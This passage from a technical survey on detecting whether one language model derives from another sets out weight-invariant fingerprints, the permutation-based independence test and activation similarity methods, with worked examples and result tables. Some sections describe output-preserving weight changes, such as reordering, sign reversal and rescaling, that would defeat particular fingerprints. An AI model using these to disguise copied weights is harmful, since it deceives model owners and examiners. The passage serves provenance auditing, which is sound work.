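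On LLaMA-2-7B, the official chat version scored 0.995 and none of seven independent models scored above 0.0004. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of the four public derivatives whose cosine fell by more than 93%, the score from their own method changed by less than 0.0000001.

They also ran controlled tests on the 45 pairs of small language models described earlier and on 52 pairs of even smaller networks made of feed-forward blocks. "Separation" in the table is the gap between the average scores of derivatives and independent models, in standard deviations.

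| Models and change | AUC, signature | AUC, cosine | Separation, signature | Separation, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward networks, unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.0 | 76.3 |
| Units reordered | 1.00 | 0.86 | 53.0 | 2.1 |
| Units strongly rescaled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.0 | 76.3 |
| Reordered and rescaled | 1.00 | 0.80 | 53.0 | 1.8 |
| Reordered, rescaled, then fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.80 | 49.1 | 1.8 |
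| Language models, unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 31.0 | 30.7 |
| Units reordered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 31.0 | 0.8 |

The plain cosine works slightly better than the signature on unchanged feed-forward networks, but reordering removes nearly all of its advantage. In the language models, it still ranks every derivative above every independent model after reordering, but the margins are too small for any threshold to be safe.

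Strong rescaling did not change the reported separation, which is puzzling. It multiplied each unit by a random factor between 0.1 and 10, which should lower the cosine between a matrix and its rescaled copy to about 0.65 if the matrix's rows are of equal size. The results for reordering agree with the theory.

The signature is fast to compute. A comparison of two small language models took 5 milliseconds. For LLaMA-2-7B, the products require about 6 trillion multiplications per model, which a modern graphics processor completes in seconds.

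However, the signature has a serious gap because it is not invariant to reordering the shared coordinates, which turns M into PMPᵀ. In the two-coordinate example, swapping the coordinates lowers the cosine between the centered matrices from 1 to 0.43, and with thousands of coordinates a random reordering would bring it close to zero. Thakur and Khoury argue that normalisation rules out rotations, but their argument does not cover reorderings, which Zeng and colleagues prove leave the outputs the same. The reordering tests did not include this case because they moved only the hidden units inside each block.

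### Reversing the changes before comparing

Methods of the second kind first look for the order in which the two models' units match. Thakur and Khoury tested one, a version of Git Re-Basin that pairs the hidden units of two models block by block and corrects their scale. It also kept an AUC of 1 throughout, but it took 388 milliseconds per pair of small language models, 76 times as long as the signature, because it solves a separate matching problem for every block.

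AWM, the method of Zeng and colleagues, solves only one such problem for the coordinates of the whole model. It takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain and treats each coordinate as a list of numbers, one per token. Then it computes the cosine between every coordinate of the reference model and every coordinate of the suspect model. Suppose that, in a model with two coordinates, the cosines are as follows:

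| | Suspect coordinate 1 | Suspect coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference coordinate 1 | 0.10 | −0.98 |
| Reference coordinate 2 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

If signs are ignored, pairing 1 with 2 and 2 with 1 gives a total of 1.95, while keeping the order gives 0.15. The method therefore chooses the swap, and the negative cosine shows that one coordinate also had its sign reversed. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total is called the linear assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly, even for thousands of coordinates. About 100 shared tokens are enough for the method to work.

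After restoring the order and signs, AWM still has to deal with the rotations that rotary encoding permits inside the queries and keys. Estimating them would introduce many unknowns, so Zeng and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores them. For a query matrix, let X = W_qᵀ, with one row per shared coordinate. The table K = XXᵀ records how similar each pair of rows is. A rotation V of the query coordinates turns X into XV, and since (XV)(XV)ᵀ = XXᵀ, the table stays the same. If L is the corresponding table for the other model, then

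CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC subtracts row and column averages from the tables, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products, apart from a constant factor. AWM calculates this for the query and key matrices of every layer and averages the absolute values.

The diagonal entries of K and L are sums of squares, so they are always positive, which makes unrelated tables look somewhat alike. AWM uses an unbiased estimate that leaves out the diagonal and corrects the averages. In the paper's tests, fine-tuned derivatives lay 356 standard deviations from the average independent pair with the unbiased estimate, but only 18 with the ordinary one. Among 90 pairs of independent models, the highest AWM score was 0.015, compared with 0.12 for HuRef. AWM also separated the heavily trained derivatives in the paper's collection from independent models. The whole comparison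 takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

The rotary equation also allows a change that Zeng and colleagues do not list. A modifier can multiply a pair of query coordinates by some factor and divide the matching key coordinates by the same factor. This is not a rotation, so it affects the CKA score. If the rows of the query matrix behaved like independent random vectors, factors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1 and 10 would lower an exact copy's score from 1 to about 0.47. That is still far above the scores of independent models, so moderate rescaling would weaken AWM without defeating it.

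Matrix-Driven Instant Review (MDIR), the method that Ruichong Zhang applied to Pangu, starts with a more general alignment, the best rotation between two models' token vectors. A polar decomposition provides it. If E₁ and E₂ are the embedding matrices, restricted to shared tokens, the decomposition splits their product into an orthogonal part Q (the rotation, possibly with a reflection) and a symmetric part H that only stretches:

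E₁ᵀE₂ = QH

The sum that Zhang reported for Pangu measures how close Q is to a permutation matrix. In that comparison, the product requires about 2.7 trillion multiplications and the decomposition requires a similar amount of work, which takes minutes on a desktop computer.

### Which changes each method withstands

The table applies the equations above to each method. "Not used" means that the method ignores the matrices being changed, so the change cannot affect it. The last column assumes that the examiner first multiplies each model's normalisation weights into the matrices that follow them.

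| Method | Feed-forward units reordered | Shared coordinates reordered | Value and output changed by C | Queries and keys rotated or rescaled | Shared coordinates rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GhostSpec | Not used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SELF | Not used | Yes | Not used | Yes | Yes |
| Residual signatures | Yes | No | Not used | Not used | No |
| AWM | Not used | Yes | Not used | Rotation only | No |
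| MDIR, embedding test | Not used | Yes | Not used | Not used | In part |

MDIR is marked "in part" because the polar decomposition would still find the rotation. However, it would no longer resemble a permutation matrix, so Zhang's sum would not detect the match. An examiner could instead check how closely the rotated embeddings agree, or use the rotation to align the other matrices.

The assumption about normalisation weights matters. Zhu and colleagues, who developed independence tests for language models, found output-preserving changes outside the class that HuRef was designed to withstand. The equations above give an example that also affects newer methods. In each block, a modifier can reverse the sign of a random half of the normalisation weights and of the matching columns in the next matrices. The two reversals cancel, so the outputs stay the same. But the fingerprint formulas omit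 the normalisation weights, so HuRef's tables, the residual signatures and the AWM score would all change drastically. AWM would not detect the reversed signs because it infers signs from the embeddings, which the modifier has not changed.

GhostSpec and SELF would withstand the sign reversal because it changes neither the singular values nor SELF's eigenvalues. They are vulnerable to a variant in which the modifier multiplies the normalisation weights by unequal factors and divides the matching columns by the same factors. Neither modification affects MDIR's embedding test, because the embeddings do not change.

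These weaknesses follow from the formulas rather than from experiments. The examiner can remove both the sign reversal and the unequal factors by multiplying the normalisation weights into the next matrices before computing anything. This does not protect residual signatures or AWM against a full rotation of the shared coordinates. For that, the examiner would need an alignment like Zhang's. SELF has been tested indirectly against such rotations, because SliceGPT applies them before pruning. Zhang and colleagues pruned Llama2-7B with SliceGPT until it was barely usable, and its distance from the original stayed below the threshold of 24.

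## How can one test whether two models were trained independently?

Invariants and alignment can undo changes that disguise a model, but the examiner still needs to know how high a similarity score must be to rule out chance as a plausible explanation. The methods described so far mostly set this threshold by scoring other independent models of the same architecture, which are scarce. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues presented a test at the International Conference on Machine Learning that makes its own comparison models by shuffling the reference model. It gives a p-value, the probability that two independent models would score at least as high as the pair being tested. An examiner who reports two models as related only when the p-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly report at most 1% of independent pairs, whichever similarity score the test uses.

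The claim under test, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, is that the weights of the reference model (θ₁) and the suspect model (θ₂) are statistically independent:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random. Everything else, including the training data, its order and the learning rate, is part of a fixed procedure A that turns starting weights θ⁰ into a finished model θ = A(θ⁰). If two models' starting weights are independent, the finished models are too.

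### Shuffled copies as a comparison group

Before training, a developer fills the matrices with random numbers. Every hidden unit of a feed-forward part gets its numbers from the same distribution, so a set of starting weights with units 1 and 2 swapped is exactly as probable as the original set. The usual training algorithms, such as Adam, also apply the same rule to every unit regardless of its position. If the developer had swapped units 1 and 2 before training, the result would have been the same finished model with units 1 and 2 swapped. For any shuffle π of the hidden units,

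π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰))

The left side is a shuffled copy of the finished model, which takes almost no work to make. The right side is the model that a complete training run would have produced from different but equally probable starting weights. Shuffling therefore gives the examiner the results of other training runs without having to carry them out. The original and its copies are "exchangeable", which means that their joint probability does not depend on their order.

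If the suspect model is independent, its weights contain no information about the order in which the reference model's units happened to start. The original then has no advantage over its copies. The examiner makes T copies, scores the similarity of each to the suspect model, and finds the original's rank among them:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the original) / (T + 1)

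With 99 copies, the original of an independent pair is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. If three copies score higher, the p-value is 0.04. A derivative normally keeps its units in the reference model's order, so the original beats all 99 copies and the p-value is 1/100. It cannot fall any lower, because the original also comes first in one out of every 100 independent pairs. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 copies, each of which the examiner would have to compare with the suspect model across billions of weights. (If scores tie exactly, the test of Zhu and colleagues breaks the tie at random, which keeps all ranks equally likely.)

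The proof makes assumptions about the training of only one of the two models, so a developer who trained the reference model can check them without having to trust the suspect model's provider. The assumptions would fail if, for example, the learning rate depended on a unit's position. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also breaks the equation above once the random choices are fixed. Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to random training procedures, including dropout, and note that developers of language models now rarely use dropout.

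### One matching instead of many copies

To get below 0.01 without millions of copies, Zhu and colleagues replaced the similarity score with one whose distribution is known in advance. For a matrix with one row per hidden unit, such as U, they compute the cosine between every row of the reference model's matrix and every row of the suspect model's. Then they find the one-to-one matching of units with the highest total cosine. This is the same assignment problem that AWM solves for the shared coordinates. The following invented example has five units.

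| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Suspect 4 | Suspect 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Reference 2 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Reference 3 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Reference 4 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Reference 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Units 1, 2 and 5 match their counterparts. Further training has changed units 3 and 4 so much that swapping them gives a higher total (0.47 + 0.52) than keeping them in place (0.41 + 0.44). The best matching is therefore 1, 2, 4, 3, 5.

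The test then measures how close this is to the identity ordering 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, using Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between a unit's position and that of its match, and h is the number of units,

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orderings of five units, only the identity and the four swaps of neighbours correlate at least this well, so the p-value is 5/120, or 0.042. An independent model might produce the matching 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. Its squared differences add up to 26, which gives r = −0.3. Of the 120 orderings, 89 have a correlation at least this high, so the p-value is 0.74.

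Counting orderings works because every ordering is equally probable when the models are independent. Shuffling the reference model's units shuffles the matching in the same way, and every shuffle was equally likely to begin with. The test also avoids a problem with plain similarity scores because it counts only agreement in order as evidence. Independent models may learn units that do the same job, but such a unit could be number 17 in one model and number 9,204 in the other.

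Nobody can count the orderings of 11,008 units, so the test converts r into

t = r √((h − 2) / (1 − r²))

and looks up the p-value in Student's t-distribution, a standard table in statistics. For five units this is crude, giving 0.019 instead of 0.042. With thousands of units the agreement is good for p-values of ordinary size, but the exponent of a value like 10⁻³⁰⁰ should not be taken literally.

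Each of a model's L blocks gives its own p-value, and Fisher's method combines them. It computes

X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

which, for independent models, follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Two blocks with p-values of 0.042 combine to 0.013, and 32 such blocks combine to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The method requires p-values that are independent of one another. Zhu and colleagues prove that these are, because the units of one block can be shuffled without touching any other block.

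The same reasoning applies to any other random ordering. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) correlates the order of the training examples with the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to them, so the examiner needs the training record but not the suspect model's weights.

### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues applied three versions of the test to 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. One version measured the Euclidean distance between all the weights of two models and used 99 shuffled copies. The other two matched units and combined the results from the 32 blocks. One of these matched units by their rows in U, the other by their activations on random sequences of tokens. The 21 models form 210 pairs and fall into six families, each descended from one base model. All three versions identified all 69 pairs within a family.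 The table shows some comparisons with Llama 2-7B. "Below limit" means less than 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest positive number that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can represent at full precision.

| Suspect model | Related to Llama 2? | Distance, 99 copies | Matching by U | Matching by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (first version) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
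| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | Below limit | Below limit |
| CodeLlama-7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below limit | Below limit |
| Llemma-7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below limit | Below limit |

The plain cosine between OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-2-7B was about 600 times higher than chance predicts, but OpenLLaMA's p-values in this test are unremarkable, because any similarity that doesn't depend on the order of the models' units also raises the scores of the shuffled copies. An earlier study had dismissed Euclidean distance as unreliable because some derivatives are farther from their parent than independent models are. Zhu and colleagues suggest that comparing against shuffled copies in effect puts the distances of different pairs on a common scale.

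Llemma, which descends from Llama 2 through CodeLlama, is the hardest case in the table because it was trained on a further 750 billion tokens. Such training can change a unit a great deal without affecting the test, because the unit keeps its position. The test works as long as some of the units remain more similar to their own ancestors than to the other 11,007 units in the block.

Zhu and colleagues also examined Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model. Matching by U gave a p-value below the limit for Miqu and Llama 2-70B, compared with 0.57 for Llama 3.1-70B and 0.54 for Palmyra-Fin-70B, two other models of the same shape. Miqu was therefore not built from scratch. Llama 2 was already public when Miqu appeared, which supports their conclusion that Miqu derives from it.

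To check whether two very similar training runs could trigger a false alarm, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models with the architecture of OLMo, an open research model. Public models from different developers could not settle this because they also differ in their data and settings. The two new models used the same dataset and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the three versions of the test gave twelve p-values between 0.06 and 0.93, none low enough to raise a false alarm. The proof already guarantees this result when its assumptions hold, so the experiment mainly confirms that real training satisfies them.

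### The robust version

The matching test relies on the suspect model's units still being in their original order. If a modifier shuffles the derivative in the toy example so that its best matching becomes 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the p-value rises to 0.74, the same as for the independent model. The examiner would miss the copy but would not accuse anyone wrongly. The test also requires both models to have the same number of hidden units.

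Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that ignores the original order. It relies on the fact that anyone who reorders the rows of G has to reorder the rows of U identically, and it has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the gate activations Gx and the up-projection activations Ux in each block.
2. Match the two models' units by their gate activations.
3. Match them again, separately, by their up-projection activations.
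4. Compute the rank correlation between the two matchings, convert it as before, and combine the blocks by Fisher's method.

For the shuffled derivative in the toy example, matching units by their gate activations gives the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, and matching them by their up-projection activations gives the same order. The correlation between the two matchings is therefore 1, which only one ordering in 120 would achieve by chance. For an independent model, the two matchings should differ, because its units have no true counterparts in the original model.

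Using activations instead of weights also removes other disguises. If a modifier rotates the shared coordinates and adjusts G to compensate, the weights in G change but the vector Gx does not. Rescaling a row of U changes the length of that unit's list of activations, which the cosine ignores. Zhu and colleagues disguised an exact copy of Llama 2-7B by combining reordering, rotation, rescaling and new normalisation weights. Matching by U then gave 0.52 and matching by activations gave 0.32, as if the models were independent. The three HuRef similarities fell to between 0.08 and 0.10, while independent models reached 0.13. The robust test still gave a value below the limit. (The HuRef figures are for the published formulas, without first multiplying the normalisation weights into the next matrices.)

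The robust test's output resembles a p-value, but there is no proof that it is one. The original test's guarantee depends on the random order of the units, which the robust test discards. If feed-forward units of independent models come to correspond, as Ruichong Zhang warns, both matchings could pair these units and would then agree more often than expected by chance.

The evidence that this rarely happens is empirical. Across the 141 unrelated pairs among the 21 models, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, while all 69 related pairs fell below the limit. But the models come from six families, which give only 15 pairs of base models, and fine-tuned versions of the same base are not separate evidence. The sample is therefore large enough to support a cutoff of a few percent, but too small to show how often independent models would produce a value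 of 10⁻¹⁰.

The OLMo pair also leaves some doubt. Its robust values fell from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 over the four checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues see little difference between the checkpoints, and chance could well explain the decline. However, 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of what Llama 2 trained on, and two models trained on the same data would be the most likely to develop matching units. A longer training run would settle the question.

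For models without a gate, such as GPT-2, Zhu and colleagues first train a new gated network to imitate the feed-forward part of each model on random inputs, then compare the two imitations. The test gave 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independent predecessor. The imitations contain no weights from the original feed-forward parts, so their units seem to correspond because the originals compute nearly the same function. The robust test therefore responds to what a block computes as well as to inherited weights, which helps to explain why it still works after single layers are retrained. A block trained from scratch to imitate a block of another model could also count as related, though it is independent by the definition used here.

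### Locating reused layers

The robust test can compare every block of one model with every block of another, because it works on single blocks and accepts different numbers of hidden units. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B from 32 blocks with 14,336 hidden units each to 28 blocks with 8,192 each, and the test can show which blocks Meta kept.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 896 pairs of blocks and counted a pair as matched if its value was below 0.0001. If the values behave like p-values, a search of that size should produce about 0.09 false matches by chance. Every block of the smaller model matched exactly one block of the larger, in the same order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of Llama 3.1-8B had no counterpart, which suggests that Meta removed one block in six over that stretch. The matching also indicates that Meta kept units from across the full range of 14,336 positions, not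 just the first 8,192.

The test matched 13 of the 16 blocks in Llama 3.2-1B to blocks in the larger Llama 3.1-8B. The first six match the larger model's first six, the next five match its blocks 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, and the last two match its blocks 31 and 32. Blocks 12, 13 and 14 of the smaller model have no match. If the pattern of every third block continued, they would correspond to blocks 24, 27 and 30, so they probably come from there but have changed too much for the test to recognise. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a developer built a block from scratch.

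Matching by weights can be applied to single matrices. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines attention with other kinds of layers, and its developers took some of its layers from Mistral-7B. In the first block, Zhu and colleagues obtained p-values of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the query matrix and 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the value matrix, but 0.52 and 0.72 for the matrices G and U. They conclude that the models probably share the embeddings and some of the attention matrices. They did not combine these p-values because Fisher's method requires a kind of independence that matrices in the same block don't have.

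### What a tiny p-value leaves open

A p-value of 0.01 means that 1% of independently trained pairs would appear at least as similar as the two models being tested. It is not the probability that the models are independent, which also depends on how plausible copying was before the test. When the p-value is near 10⁻³⁰⁰, this distinction hardly matters, and the remaining question is how the two models are related.

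Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not distinguish a model and its fine-tuned version from two descendants of a common ancestor. For example, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Orca-2-7B both come from Llama 2, so the test identifies them as related although neither derives from the other. The examiner also needs other evidence to establish which of two models came first.

The size of the p-value is also a poor measure of how much of a model someone copied. In a block with 11,008 units, a rank correlation of only 0.1 gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁵, because so many units contribute. When Fisher's method combines the p-values from all the blocks, one block can dominate the result. If a single block had a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ and the other 31 were unremarkable, the combined value would still be about 10⁻²⁵⁹. To find out how much the models share, an examiner has to look at each block separately.

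Ruichong Zhang's method, MDIR, produces even smaller p-values, but under a different null hypothesis. It assumes that the best rotation between the token vectors of two unrelated models is completely random, which is an idealisation, whereas the permutation test derives its comparison from how the reference model was initialised and trained. In a revised version of the MDIR paper, *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) deleted Qwen2.5-0.5B's embedding matrix and trained a new one from zeros with a different vocabulary, while the rest of the model continued training from its old weights. After 1.6 billion tokens, the new embeddings showed no significant relationship to the old ones. After 12 billion, the p-value was 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶, because training with the inherited layers had brought the new embeddings into the same coordinates as the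 old ones. The p-value is therefore good evidence that the models are related, but not that the embeddings were copied.

Two models can be related without any copying of trained weights. Computers generate random starting weights from a short number called a seed, and the same program with the same seed and model shape normally produces the same starting weights. The null hypothesis of independence is then false, however much the later training differs, and Zhang and Goldstein count such models as related. Two teams that ran the same public training code without changing its default seed could therefore fail an independence test even though neither copied the other's model. They could refute an accusation of copying by publishing the seed and an early checkpoint.

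Copying may be legitimate even when it is proven. Vicuna's developers, for example, openly built on Llama 2. Whether a developer had permission depends on the licence and on what the developer disclosed. Zhang and Goldstein write that their method can provide evidence of copying but is not meant for direct accusations, and that any finding needs careful legal and ethical interpretation.

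## What do internal activations reveal about a model's origin?

Zhu and colleagues used activations, the vectors a model computes while it processes a text, to match the units of two models one by one. An examiner can also compare activations without matching units. The examiner gives both models the same texts, records one vector per text from each, and checks whether texts with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. The two models can have different numbers of layers and coordinates because this method compares only the relations between texts.

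### CKA on activations

Let X hold the reference model's vectors, with one row per text, and let Y hold the suspect model's. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ record how similar each pair of texts is within each model. Centered kernel alignment, which AWM applies to weights, is the cosine between these tables once their row and column averages have been subtracted:

CKA(X, Y) = cos(HKH, HLH)

where the matrix H does the subtracting.

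Suppose a reference model with two coordinates gives three texts the vectors (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The averages are already zero, and the table is

K = [[4, −2, −2], [−2, 2, 0], [−2, 0, 2]]

A modifier rotates the coordinates by 90 degrees and doubles them, so the same texts now have the vectors (0, 4), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The cosine between each text's old and new vectors is 0, but the new table is 4K, so CKA is 1. Any rotation would leave CKA at 1, because rotations cancel as they do in AWM. So would multiplying every coordinate by a common factor c, because that only multiplies the whole table by c². Scaling the coordinates by unequal factors would change the score.

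As a result, none of the output-preserving changes discussed earlier affect CKA on the vectors between blocks. Changes inside the attention or feed-forward part do not reach these vectors, and reordering or rotating the shared coordinates only rotates them. The examiner also does not have to multiply the normalisation weights into the next matrices first.

An independent model might give the three texts the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). This places the first two texts close together and the third apart, whereas the reference model places the first apart from the other two. Multiplying the two models' tables entry by entry and adding the results gives 28. The same calculation for each table with itself gives 40, so CKA is 28/40 = 0.70. That is high for two models that group the texts differently. The diagonal entries contribute 20 of the 28.

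Using more texts reduces this effect. If two unrelated models produced random vectors spread evenly over p coordinates, their expected score with m texts would be about p/(p + m). With 4,096 coordinates and 200 texts, that is still 0.95. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so unrelated models usually score much lower. The unbiased estimate that AWM uses would remove most of the problem, but the best-known activation method uses the ordinary formula.

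### REEF

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced that method in *REEF*, and later papers use it as their baseline. They first tried a small classifier, trained on vectors from layer 18 of Llama-2-7B to tell true answers from false ones. It was right about 80% of the time on vectors from fine-tuned versions of the model, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, on vectors from unrelated models such as Mistral-7B. The classifier only accepts vectors of the length it was built for, and reordering their coordinates defeats it. CKA can compare vectors of different lengths, and reordering the coordinates doesn't change its result.

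The main test used 200 texts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to compare every layer of Llama-2-7B with every layer of each suspect model. The average similarity was 0.9585 for derivatives and 0.2361 for unrelated models. Layer 18 alone gave 0.9973 for derivatives and 0.2223 for unrelated models, so later tests used only that layer. The scores of unrelated models fell as the number of texts grew and levelled off at 200 to 300. The gap between derivatives and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only 0.5 on ToxiGen, a dataset for studying toxic language.

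Other teams have since run REEF on their own collections, with less clear results. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested it on 22 suspect models with documented parents, with 19 candidate parents to choose from. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of the models and among the top three for 21. Its AUC was 0.968 when the wrong candidates came from other model families. REEF therefore usually finds the right family, but it can rank a close relative above the true parent.

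Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, had worse results with REEF. Its scores barely differed when they compared Llama-3.2-3B with a fine-tuned version of it, with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B and with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. They blame the safetensors file format, but this is implausible because the format only stores the weights and cannot affect activations if the software loads them correctly. A difference in texts, settings or models is a more likely cause.

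### AttnDiff

Some methods from 2026 examine how activations change instead of where they lie. Trajectory fingerprints, for example, track a text's activations from layer to layer. *AttnDiff* changes the text slightly and measures how the model's attention shifts.

The method uses 60 pairs of prompts, ten each from programming, mathematics, economics, medicine, everyday questions and safety. Each pair has an original prompt and an edited one, which differ by one word that reverses the meaning. For example, one prompt says that parallel lines "never" intersect and the other says they "always" do. For each prompt, every attention head produces a table showing how much each token draws on the tokens before it. If the edit changes the number of tokens, the method averages neighbouring entries to make the two tables equal in size. It then subtracts the original prompt's table from the edited prompt's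 and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 3,072 numbers per pair. These numbers form a table with one row for each of the 60 pairs, and the method uses CKA to compare the tables of two models.

The subtraction removes much of what depends on the prompts' subject and grammar, because the two prompts share nearly all their words. It lowered the average similarity between eight unrelated models and Llama-2-7B from 0.37 to 0.16. The average for eleven derivatives rose from 0.88 to 0.99, mostly because of two models with long continued training. With 15 or fewer prompt pairs, unrelated models still looked alike.

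The larger test in *AttnDiff* covers 36 derivatives of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. The AttnDiff method had an AUC of 0.9883, compared with 0.9867 for REEF. There are 1,188 pairs of a derivative and an unrelated model, so AttnDiff ranked about two more pairs correctly than REEF did.

The paper's summary gives a similarity below 0.22 for unrelated models, but its results at fixed thresholds are less favourable. At a threshold of 0.25, the method found all 36 derivatives, and 81.82% of the models it flagged were derivatives. It must therefore have flagged 44 models, including 8 of the 33 unrelated ones, a false positive rate of 24%. At a threshold of 0.90, it had no false positives but missed 8 derivatives.

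### Functional networks

In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) borrow a technique from brain research for finding regions whose activity rises and falls together. They run a model on ten passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and record a block's output for every token. They then divide this activity into 64 components using independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into sources that are as independent as possible. The units with the largest weights in a component form a "functional network".

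The method averages the activity of a network's units at each token to give a curve for each passage. It then computes Spearman's rank correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other (64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons) and averages each correlation over the ten passages. The final score is the highest average, so two models need only one well-matched pair of networks to score highly. Liu and colleagues regard correlations above 0.5 as strong. The table shows some of their results, with CKA scores for the same pairs of models.

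| Models compared | Relation | CKA | FNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | Derivative | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | Derivative with added layers | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | Same developer, older generation | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Same developer, smaller model | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | Independent | 0.79 | 0.38 |
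| ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B | Independent | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | Independent | 0.42 | 0.21 |

(The Qwen models in the table are the instruction-tuned versions.)

CKA performs badly here, rating ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B as far more similar than Mistral-7B and its derivative Solar. This may be because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the vectors vary most, so a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the score. An examiner who took a threshold from the REEF paper would have accused the wrong developer, so each set-up needs its own threshold.

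FNF separates the independent pairs from the derivatives, but the Qwen models fall among the derivatives. Qwen1.5-7B scores 0.5752 against Qwen2.5-7B, almost the same as Solar's 0.5743 against Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because they want to identify a model's family. It may be a false alarm for an examiner who wants to know whether one model contains another's weights, since models from one developer can share data and methods without sharing weights. The FNF results cover individual pairs and don't include an error rate for a larger collection.

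### Gradient fingerprints

A gradient describes how a result would change if each weight changed slightly. TensorGuard, the method of Wu and colleagues, computes gradients without any probe texts. It feeds a random vector x into a single weight matrix W and takes the length of the output o = Wx as the result. The gradient is then

G = (o / ‖o‖) xᵀ

The method repeats this 30 times with different kinds of noise and summarises the gradients by their average, standard deviation, size and distribution shape, with separate figures for the attention, feed-forward and embedding matrices. These figures and the numbers of weights and layers form a fingerprint of 16 numbers.

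Wu and colleagues tested the fingerprinting method on 8 base models and 50 derivatives. They clustered the fingerprints, using each base model as the starting point of a group, and this matched 47 of the 50 derivatives (94%) to the right base model.

However, the formula suggests that the fingerprint mostly describes a model's architecture. The vector o/‖o‖ always has length 1, so the size of G equals the length of x whatever weights W contains. The standard deviation then follows from the number of entries. In the published fingerprint of Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, the size of the feed-forward gradients is 58.10 and their standard deviation is 0.01418, which is 58.10 divided by 4,096, the square root of the number of entries in a feed-forward matrix. Sizes and standard deviations make up eight of the 16 numbers, and the counts of weights and layers make up two more. (One kind of noise is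 calculated from the weights, which slightly loosens this argument.)

The eight base models all differ in shape, and fine-tuning normally preserves shape, so the number of weights alone might have been enough to match most of the derivatives to their base models. One of the three misclassified models was a version of Gemma 3 whose name indicates that someone had removed its image-processing part, which would change that number. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to extensive fine-tuning. A fairer test would include independent models of the same shape, such as Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA. With gradients, the examiner doesn't have to choose texts, but the experiment does not establish that gradients show which model another was derived from.

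### Can shared training data cause a match?

The main objection to activation methods is that models trained on similar data may arrange texts in similar ways. For example, both must learn that a question about vaccines is more closely related to medicine than to geometry. The permutation test of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by counting only agreement in the order of units, which independently trained models should not share. CKA ignores that order by design. This makes it hard to hide a copy by rearranging its weights, but it also discards the evidence that best distinguishes copying from similar learning.

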